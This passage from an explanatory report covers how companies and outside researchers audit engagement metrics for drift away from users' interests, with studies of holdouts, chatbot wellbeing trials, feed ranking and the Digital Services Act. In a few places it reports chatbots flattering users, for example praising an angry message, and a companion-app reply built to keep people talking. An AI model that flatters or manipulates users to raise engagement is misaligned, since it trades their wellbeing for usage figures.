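Detecting an effect half that size would take 9 million people per group. For the larger effect, a holdout of about 1.1 million is enough if the company compares it with all its other users and there are very many of them.

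Long experiments have other drawbacks. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and the held-out users may miss an improvement. If the company is testing a safety measure, those users may see material that the measure would have removed. Meta describes a variant that exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, instead of a group of users.

A holdout can also miss harm that reaches both groups. If creators respond to a new ranking by posting more clickbait, people on the old ranking will see some of it too, and the comparison will understate the damage. Many companies keep adding changes to one side of a long experiment, so they learn the combined effect of a year's work but not how much each change contributed.

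A single holdout can show that an early gain turned into a loss. A company needs a series of holdouts, begun at different times, to show that the metric drifted and was not just badly chosen from the start. For example, changes that raised clicks might have increased use a year later in holdouts begun in 2022 but reduced it in those begun in 2025.

### Effects that changed sign

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way, and Sigerson and colleagues add a third.

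| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking of a random group's feeds | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook filtered notifications to keep only relevant ones | Time spent down at first | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

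Facebook called the first of these its minimum integrity holdout. The quality terms that made the most difference were penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The penalties seemed to reduce activity on Facebook after a month but to protect it after two years.

A likely explanation is that people click on a misleading headline at once but take much longer to lose the habit of visiting. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a seven-day test would show about 15% of the full effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

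The published evidence for these cases is thin. The Facebook holdout is known from an internal document and a journalist's book, and the YouTube result from a company insider quoted in another book. Cunningham and colleagues give no margin of error for either result and no figure for Facebook's later decline. None of the three cases demonstrates drift, because there is no record that similar changes once had different results.

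### Checking a proxy against past experiments

To validate a proxy, analysts need many experiments in which they measured both the proxy and the long-run outcome. Each experiment is one point on a chart, with its effect on the proxy on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. The slope of a line fitted to the points estimates how much the outcome changes when a product change raises the proxy by one unit. Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, calls this slope a conversion factor.

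Cunningham argues that comparing experiments is generally better than comparing users, since heavy clickers may be loyal for other reasons.

Analysts can look for drift by fitting one line to older experiments and another to newer ones. But a naive regression can hide the change because of the shared error described earlier, which arises when a group happens to contain keener users.

Suppose that across a set of recent experiments, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 2, and their covariance with the true effects on long-run use is −1. More clicks therefore go with less use. Sampling noise adds 3 to the variance and 2 to the covariance:

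true slope = −1 / 2 = −0.5

naive slope = (−1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = +0.2

Suppose the true covariance was +1 a few years earlier, with everything else the same. The true slope has fallen from +0.5 to −0.5, but the naive slope has only fallen from +0.6 to +0.2. An analyst looking at the naive slope would conclude that clicks had become a weaker proxy, when they had become a harmful target.

Larger experiments reduce the bias, but adding more experiments of the same size doesn't, because each has the same bias. With four times as many users in each experiment, the noise terms shrink to a quarter and the naive slope becomes −0.18, which at least has the right sign. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* found that the naive slope at Netflix was about 50% steeper when each experiment had one million users than when each had 15 million.

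Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to detect the problem. Analysts randomly reshuffle which users count as treated, so that no true effects remain, and then redraw the chart. If a strong relationship still appears, it comes from noise.

### Splitting each experiment

Experiment splitting removes the shared error by measuring the two effects on different people. Analysts randomly divide each experiment's users into halves A and B, each with its own treatment and control groups. They estimate the effect on clicks in A and on long-run use in B. An excess of keen users in A's treatment group doesn't affect the estimate from B, so the noise no longer adds to the covariance.

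In the example, the covariance between clicks in A and use in B is −1 on average, which is the true value. Getting the slope right takes one more step. Halving the number of users doubles the noise variance in clicks from 3 to 6, so an ordinary regression across the halves would give:

−1 / (2 + 6) = −0.125

The sign is right but the slope is too shallow. Analysts can correct the slope by dividing by the covariance between clicks in A and clicks in B, which is free of noise and averages 2. This gives −0.5. They can then swap the halves and average the two results.

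*Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (Coey and Cunningham, 2019) uses splitting for the related purpose of predicting an experiment's true effect from its noisy results. On 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, its predictions had a 44% lower mean squared error than the raw estimates. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) repeats the random division of users many times because the result depends partly on how they are divided.

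Splitting removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose that long-run use is as variable and as noisy as clicks in the example, and that everything is normally distributed. It would take about 160 experiments for the split estimate of −1 to lie two standard errors below zero. With the same 160 experiments, the naive estimate would be +1, which is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so an analyst relying on it would be confident of the wrong sign.

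Archives of real experiments can be harder to work with. Provenzano studied 262 experiments at Zalando, with a median of 2.25 million customers per group. The main business metric was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects reflected true differences between experiments, and the margin of error on that figure included zero. Split-sample estimates of the correlation between a proxy and profit reached 1.43, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1, so Provenzano used these estimates only to rank proxies.

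Provenzano also found that removing shared error can make such a ranking worse. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8, while noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. A leads by 0.8 before the correction and by only 0.2 after it. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably would take 16 times as many experiments. This is a good reason for caution when choosing among proxies. An audit for drift, however, tests whether a proxy's relationship with the outcome has changed sign, and shared error can make that test give the wrong answer.

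### Groups for whom the proxy fails

A proxy that tracks the long-run outcome on average can still move in the wrong direction for a group of users. *PROXIMA* checks for this by calling a segment of users fragile in an experiment if the effect on the proxy within that segment has the opposite sign to the long-run effect on all users. A larger share of fragile segments lowers the proxy's reliability score.

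The check, applied to early engagement metrics, rated 13% of segments fragile in advertising data and 68% in data from a short-video app. These metrics still led to the right launch decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of 30 video experiments.

These results are weaker than they look. The experiments were simulations. Launching was the right decision in all the advertising cases and all but one of the video cases, so a rule of launching everything would have done just as well. The 50 advertising experiments were random slices of a single trial, so the true effect was essentially the same in each. The reported correlation of 0.42 between short-run and long-run effects must therefore come from sampling noise, which is the error that splitting is meant to remove.

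The definition of fragility can also miss harm to a minority of users. Suppose a change raises clicks by 1% among all users. Over the long run, it raises use by 1% among nine-tenths of them and lowers it by 3% among the rest. Overall use rises by 0.6%, so the check finds no problem, even though clicks rose and use fell in the harmed group. Comparing each segment's clicks with its own long-run use would reveal this.

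That comparison needs far more data. To detect a 0.4% effect within a tenth of the user base, a company would need 2.25 million people from that tenth in each group, or 22.5 million people per group overall. Checking many segments also produces false alarms, and *PROXIMA* makes no correction for this.

### Validation does not carry over to new kinds of change

A proxy that has passed these checks may still fail on a different kind of change. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from short-run metrics, works well only among similar experiments. An index built from notification tests could be very misleading if used to judge a ranking change. Even for notifications, an index can become outdated as teams start testing different ideas.

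The Bing bug showed that the meaning of a rise in a metric depends on its cause. But one participant thought broader measures could work across several kinds of change, which seems most plausible when the changes affect users through the same mechanism.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix researchers validated a new proxy metric on 123 past tests similar to those it would later be used to evaluate. These were mainly attempts to increase engagement through changes such as better recommendations. Netflix has since computed the metric for 257 tests. The validation supports this use as long as teams keep testing similar changes.

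### How rare are reversals?

Most of the workshop participants considered reversals rare, and the group thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The largest body of evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used each user's first 14 days of data to predict average daily outcomes over 63 days, then compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, and no version that the predictions supported launching turned out to be significantly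 harmful.

Much of that agreement concerned changes with no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, so two unrelated sets of conclusions would have agreed at least 68% of the time. Of the versions a company would have launched based on the predictions, 79% also had a significant benefit in the full data. These were 65% of all versions with such a benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because a company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 50% more experiments.

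This is a reasonable commercial argument, but the study provides little evidence about slow harm. The 63-day average included the first 14 days, so some agreement between the 14-day and 63-day results was inevitable. The study also ended long before the one-year and two-year marks, when Facebook saw its reversals.

Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more common:

- changes to signals of content quality or relevance
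- aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave
- pricing tests distorted by how far ahead people book

The first two are also areas where a company can raise a metric by exploiting its users. Most experiments concern things like page layout and loading speed, so a low rate of reversals across all experiments is only partly reassuring.

The workshop paper also acknowledges that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. They stop obviously bad changes especially quickly, so they have less evidence on whether early losses would have lasted. Short tests also include too many highly active users, who may respond differently from people who visit once a month. These problems could make reversals look either rarer or more common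 than they are.

### A compulsive product can pass

All these methods test a metric against an outcome the company has chosen, usually long-run retention or revenue. Workshop participants all agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. A product that keeps people through compulsion can do well on both retention and revenue.

The v and h model from earlier shows how badly such an audit can mislead. In the model's later period, the team had used up its good ideas, and the correlation between the metric and users' interest had fallen to −0.6. The result of a long-run holdout would depend on how exploitative pull affects use over time.

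| Long-run effect of pull on use | Metric's correlation with long-run use | Metric's correlation with users' interest |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as at first | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Half as strong | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| None | 0.45 | −0.60 |
| Drives people away as strongly as it first drew them in | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The audit gives a clear warning only in the last case. Facebook's clickbait fits that case because people eventually used the site less. A habit that people resent but can't break belongs in the first or second row, where a longer or larger experiment would only make the company more confident in its metric. Some tactics may well be like this. In the companion app experiments described earlier, the "one more thing" reply kept people talking without significantly increasing their intention to quit.

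A holdout can still help if the company also surveys both groups about their lives. Facebook did this for MSI in 2018, surveying 100,000 people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. But this was a single survey, and a test for drift would need repeated ones.

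## How can a company check a metric against users' wellbeing and considered judgement?

To find out whether a metric still tracks users' interests, a company has to compare it with something other than continued use. It can do this with six kinds of check.

| Check | What the company compares with the metric | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether time was well spent or a post was worth seeing | Answers from both groups in an A/B test | Older changes raised the metric and the share of "yes" answers, but newer ones raise only the metric |
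| Asking about regret days later | Answers about sessions or posts that scored well at the time | People regret more and more of the high scorers |
| Wellbeing scales in a randomised trial | Changes in loneliness, dependence and similar outcomes | The version with the higher metric now has worse outcomes |
| Expert review | Specialists' ratings of sampled responses | Experts increasingly reject responses that users like |
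| Automated classification | The share of conversations that software flags | Flagged conversations now rise along with the metric |
| Behaviour tests before launch | Failure rates in fixed or simulated conversations | Versions that win A/B tests fail more often than past winners did |

### Asking users

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of a video app's 10,000 users are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied users answer a survey, compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones. The company hears from 600 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied people, so its satisfaction score is 75%. A redesign then cuts true satisfaction to 50% and the response rate among dissatisfied users to 2.5%. Now 500 satisfied and 125 dissatisfied people answer, and the score rises to 80%. The only sign of a problem is the drop from 800 replies to 625. A company should compare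 response rates between the groups in an A/B test and pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer.

Surveys work less well for people who enjoy flattery, because they may sincerely report that their time was well spent. Asking again later can help with some of them. Someone who sends a friend an angry message that a chatbot praised may feel differently a week later, once the friend has replied. The company has to ask former users too. Even then, regret is an imperfect guide, since good advice sometimes turns out badly and some users never discover that they got bad advice. If the company also ranks content by predicted survey answers, the survey is no longer an independent check.

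Users' preferences also reveal little about rare dangers, because a safeguard can matter a great deal to a few people without making a visible difference to everyone else. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", a feature for recognising risks that become clear only over time, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

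In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research that combined a survey, conversation analysis and a randomised trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Advanced Voice Mode, a more humanlike way of speaking with ChatGPT, prompted the research. Some outside testers had told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

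*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature. "Power users" had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of the feature's users. A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice feature was at first available only on mobile devices.

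The conversations differed more than the survey answers. The researchers ran 25 automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as seeking support or using pet names, without anyone reading the text. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some more than twice as often. Even among about 6,000 power users, most people rarely or never triggered most classifiers, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

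The two methods agreed to some extent. Among about 400 people with both kinds of data, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. But the classifiers detect emotional content, which isn't necessarily harmful. A person may seek support from a chatbot and benefit from it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, making nine conditions in all. Only 981 finished. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive)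 use.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Since everyone used a chatbot, something else could have caused these changes, such as the holidays.

People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their initial scores. The link was modest. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation.

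### Does heavy use cause the harm?

The trial can't establish whether longer use made people lonelier, because the researchers randomised the chatbot version and the topic but let participants decide how long to use it. People who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. Adjusting for initial scores accounts for that difference, but not for later events such as a break-up in the second week, which could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

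The initial scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so the study would also have missed any change during that week. All the outcomes were self-reported, the study lasted only four weeks, and people paid to discuss assigned topics may not behave like ordinary users.

The random assignment is more useful for checking a metric. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for people assigned text. At the same level of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. This is some evidence that a more engaging design isn't necessarily worse for people.

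However, one way an engaging voice might harm someone is by increasing the time they spend using it, and adjusting for time removes that effect from the comparison. Phang and colleagues also found that the engaging voice with a free choice of topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. To check a metric, a company should compare everyone who got one version with everyone who got the other, without adjusting for how much they used the product afterwards.

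### Estimating rare harms

A trial of 981 people is too small to measure harms that affect one person in a thousand, so a company has to analyse its real traffic to measure them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares were about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

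In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rates, that would be at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people, but OpenAI does not seem to have published newer ones.

The estimates cover people who show signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

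Classifier errors matter a lot when a condition is this rare. Suppose that 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 other people. The estimate is 0.07%, but it would be the same if only 200 users showed signs and the classifier caught 160 of them and wrongly flagged 540 others. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

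A steady error matters less when a company is tracking changes over time. But OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools will change. A company can tell a change in users from a change in the classifier by running each new classifier on a stored sample of old conversations.

Experts can check the software's judgements, but they also disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people each approved half the responses at random. Reviewers who see one response at a time can also miss a pattern that builds up over a long conversation. And a company may overrule its reviewers, as OpenAI did after the "vibe check" of GPT-4o.

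The measured size of an improvement can depend on who or what measures it. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult conversations about mental health, the failure rate fell from 73% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 8% for the updated one, a drop of 89%. In real traffic, the estimated drop was 65%. Clinicians comparing the updated version with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses. Some difference is expected because these figures cover different conversations and baselines. But OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which may have inflated the automated score.

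### Testing behaviour before launch

Behaviour tests can focus on situations that rarely occur in an A/B test. Suppose 0.07% of users receive a harmful response, and a company wants to detect a 20% relative increase in that rate. By the sample-size formula used for holdouts, it would need about 570,000 people per group, or 5.7 million if the starting rate were 0.007%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that A/B tests give only imprecise estimates of such harms. The company's offline tests mostly used long conversations that already contained bad behaviour from earlier models, so they are demanding but may miss a new kind of failure. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the offline tests but better in the A/B test, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the A/B result.

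OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with the simulated conversations described earlier, which can develop differently depending on what the model writes. But a test like this can still be too small for a large increase in a rare failure to reach statistical significance. On emotional reliance, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies was 1.1% for the previous default model and 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test and reported a statistically significant decline only on self-harm.

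### When the average hides a loss

Suppose a chatbot update raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points, on a scale of 0 to 10, for 99% of users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 1%:

average change = 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 2 ≈ +0.03

Suppose also that each person in the 1% already used the chatbot ten times as much as anyone else, and that the update makes them use it 20% more. Everyone else's use stays the same. Total use then rises by 1.8%. The company sees higher use and slightly higher average wellbeing, but all of the extra use comes from the people the update has harmed.

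The OpenAI and MIT trial could not have detected such a loss, because it had about 330 people for each version of the chatbot, and 1% of 330 is about three people.

Counting large losses works better than averaging. Some people's satisfaction would fall by 2 points even without the update, perhaps because they lost a job. If this happens to 5% of users without the update and 6% with it, the company needs about 8,000 people per group to detect the difference. If the standard deviation is 2 points, detecting the gain in the average would take more than 70,000 people per group, and the result would favour launching the update.

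Looking at heavy users separately also helps. If everyone who was harmed is in the heaviest tenth of users, the average change in that tenth is:

0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.155

The company should identify heavy users from their activity before the experiment, because the update itself affects how much people use the product.

Heavy use is only one possible sign of risk. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved a first episode of psychosis. A company that looked only for users who mention a past diagnosis would probably miss many of these people. Age matters too, and in August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate safety tests for users under 18.

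### A compact audit procedure

Take a company that judges its chatbot by the share of users who return each week. It could audit that metric in four steps:

1. **Write down what the metric stands for.** For example: "People come back because the chatbot helped them do something they still think was worth doing." Evidence can then count against the claim.
2. **Choose an independent measure.** The company could ask about regret a week after a conversation and have clinicians review a random sample. It should not train the model on either result. It should also check that the measures detect a known problem, such as a version of the chatbot that staff have deliberately made flattering.
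3. **Test by segment.** Compare the randomised groups as a whole, then compare previously heavy users, new users, teenagers and people seeking personal advice. Count large losses as well as averages. Repeat the test every six months to distinguish drift from a poor initial choice.
4. **Set in advance the result that triggers review.** The rule might be that weekly returns rise while regret among previously heavy users rises by at least one percentage point. Someone outside the product team should then decide whether the company can keep using the metric to approve launches. If the company tests 20 segments at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed, so the first step in a review is to repeat the test on new users.

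## What can outside researchers and legally required audits detect?

The checks described so far depend on a company being willing to run them. Outsiders usually see only what a product displays on the screen. From this they can show that a feed favours content its users say they don't want, but they can seldom tell which metric is responsible or whether that metric has drifted.

### Four ways to study a product from outside

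| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Run accounts that follow a script, such as watching every sad video to the end | How the feed responds to one kind of behaviour | Whether real people behave that way |
| Donated data | Ask users to share a copy of what the platform showed them | What real people see and, with a survey, what they think of it | How a different ranking would affect them |
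| Browser extensions | Reorder volunteers' feeds as the page loads | The effect of a different ranking on those people | Phone apps, and changes in what creators post |
| Internal documents | Read papers that staff leak or a court or regulator obtains | The metric itself, and why the company chose it | Whatever the selection of papers leaves out |

Test accounts are the simplest method. Suppose an auditor runs 50 accounts that finish every sad video and skip the rest, and 50 that treat all videos alike. If sad videos make up 40% of the first group's feed after a few hours and 5% of the second's, the recommender is responding to what the accounts watch. But because scripts run these accounts, they can't show whether the feed would bore a person or worsen their mood. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025)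 summarises studies which found that viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through outside links and their own subscriptions. Before those studies, many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there.

Only documents show the metric itself, as the leaked papers on Facebook's MSI did. With the other methods, researchers have to infer it from the feed, and different metrics can produce the same feed. Take two invented posts. The angry one has a 4% chance of a reply and a 2% chance of a like, and holds readers for 12 seconds. The calm one has a 1% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and holds them for 8 seconds. With X's 2023 weights for replies and likes, the scores are:

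angry: 13.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.55

calm: 13.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.185

The angry post comes first, but it would also come first if X ranked posts by reading time instead of replies. To tell the two metrics apart, an auditor would need posts that they rank differently, such as a long, absorbing essay that nobody replies to. Even then, a platform's many other rules could make the result hard to interpret.

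### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking chose tweets that users wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked participants how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, participants also judged the slant and whether the tweet expressed hostility to its author's political opponents.

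| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

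Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so by that measure the ranking was a success. Users also slightly preferred its tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the ones that a simple list of recent posts would have shown them. A company that looked only at the overall average would have missed this. The researchers got similar results when they used GPT-4 to judge the tweets instead of relying on participants, who might have read hostility into tweets they disagreed with.

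The newest-first feed is an imperfect baseline because the algorithm had helped users decide whom to follow, and authors may have learned to write what it rewards. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. More importantly for drift, the study covers only a little over two weeks, so it shows a gap between engagement and what users say they want, but not whether the gap was smaller in earlier years.

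Milli and colleagues also tried a remedy, re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was far less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's side. The experiment can't show what a platform could do with its full stock of posts, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

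### From the feed back to the metric

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying which part of a metric causes a mismatch. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring, tradition or security. They compared these with the values each user reported holding.

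Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a weak negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the algorithm uses replies. Among Democrats, the posts people liked or reposted correlated with their values (0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07). People often reply in order to argue, and under X's published weights a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. The algorithm may therefore have treated argumentative replies as a sign that people wanted more posts like the ones they were arguing with.

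The researchers could make this connection only because X had published its weights. Their evidence is thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and they did not test the mechanism with an experiment. X cut the weight of replies in August 2026, so researchers can now check the explanation. If replies caused the mismatch, it should have shrunk after the cut, although X may have changed other things at the same time. A team that repeated the same measurement every year could also detect drift. The two studies of X can't be combined to detect drift, because one measured whether people wanted to see tweets and the other measured values.

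### Reordering hostile posts on X

Comparing feeds does not show whether the posts change the people who see them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X that tested this without needing the company's cooperation. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method at length.

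Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their "For You" feed to the researchers' server whenever they opened it. There, a language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of eight attitudes the post expressed, including support for political violence, distrust of other people and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it scored at least 4. By that standard, about a tenth of the posts people normally saw were hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order. The process delayed the first page by about three seconds, including for the control groups.

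The experiment took place in the summer before the 2024 US election and lasted ten days for each person, with no changes to the feed for the first three. It had two trials, each with its own randomly assigned control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it raised exposure by 23%. The extension can't reach posts that X hasn't sent to the browser, so the researchers took the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

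Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two trials moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. In those surveys, anger also fell by 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by 5 with more, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

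About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. However, all participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's engagement metric promotes such posts. Political posts in the study got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement metric could therefore increase hostility just by favouring politics. Milli and colleagues have better evidence that the algorithm selects hostile tweets, because they compared the algorithm's feed with one it had not ranked.

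Accounts differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. In the earlier version of the paper, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts visited the platform 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, and liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

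A longer experiment suggests that the effect of a ranking change on engagement depends on the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an extension to alter feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which favoured content such as constructive posts or credible news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

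A browser extension can't change a phone app, where people may do much of their scrolling. It also gives creators no reason to post differently, a limitation shared by Facebook's pre-launch tests of MSI. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. In a commentary on the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn against generalising: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" (quoted by Beckwith in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*).

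### What the Digital Services Act requires

European law gives some outsiders access that extensions can't provide. The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), has special rules for very large platforms such as TikTok, which has more than 200 million users in the EU. Four of its articles matter most for auditing a metric.

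| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 34 | The platform must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, including its algorithms |
| 35 | It must reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | It must undergo an independent audit of its compliance every year |
| 40 | It must give data to approved independent researchers |

The DSA does not mention addictive design. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explain that Article 34 covers it because the risks to be assessed include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Article 25 separately bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and that ban is not limited to very large platforms.

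A platform must assess its risks at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The pre-launch assessment is of little use against metric drift, because a metric can drift without a launch. The yearly assessment could detect drift, but only if the platform compares its metric with the same measure of users' interests each time.

Independent auditors then check whether the platform has met its legal duties. European Union rules require them to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has not missed a misstatement, such as an omission or an error. This standard comes from financial auditing and suits questions such as whether a platform's report is accurate, but an accurate report can describe a harmful product. For example, a platform might truthfully state that it ranks videos by watch time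 and offers a screen-time reminder, even if the reminder has no effect.

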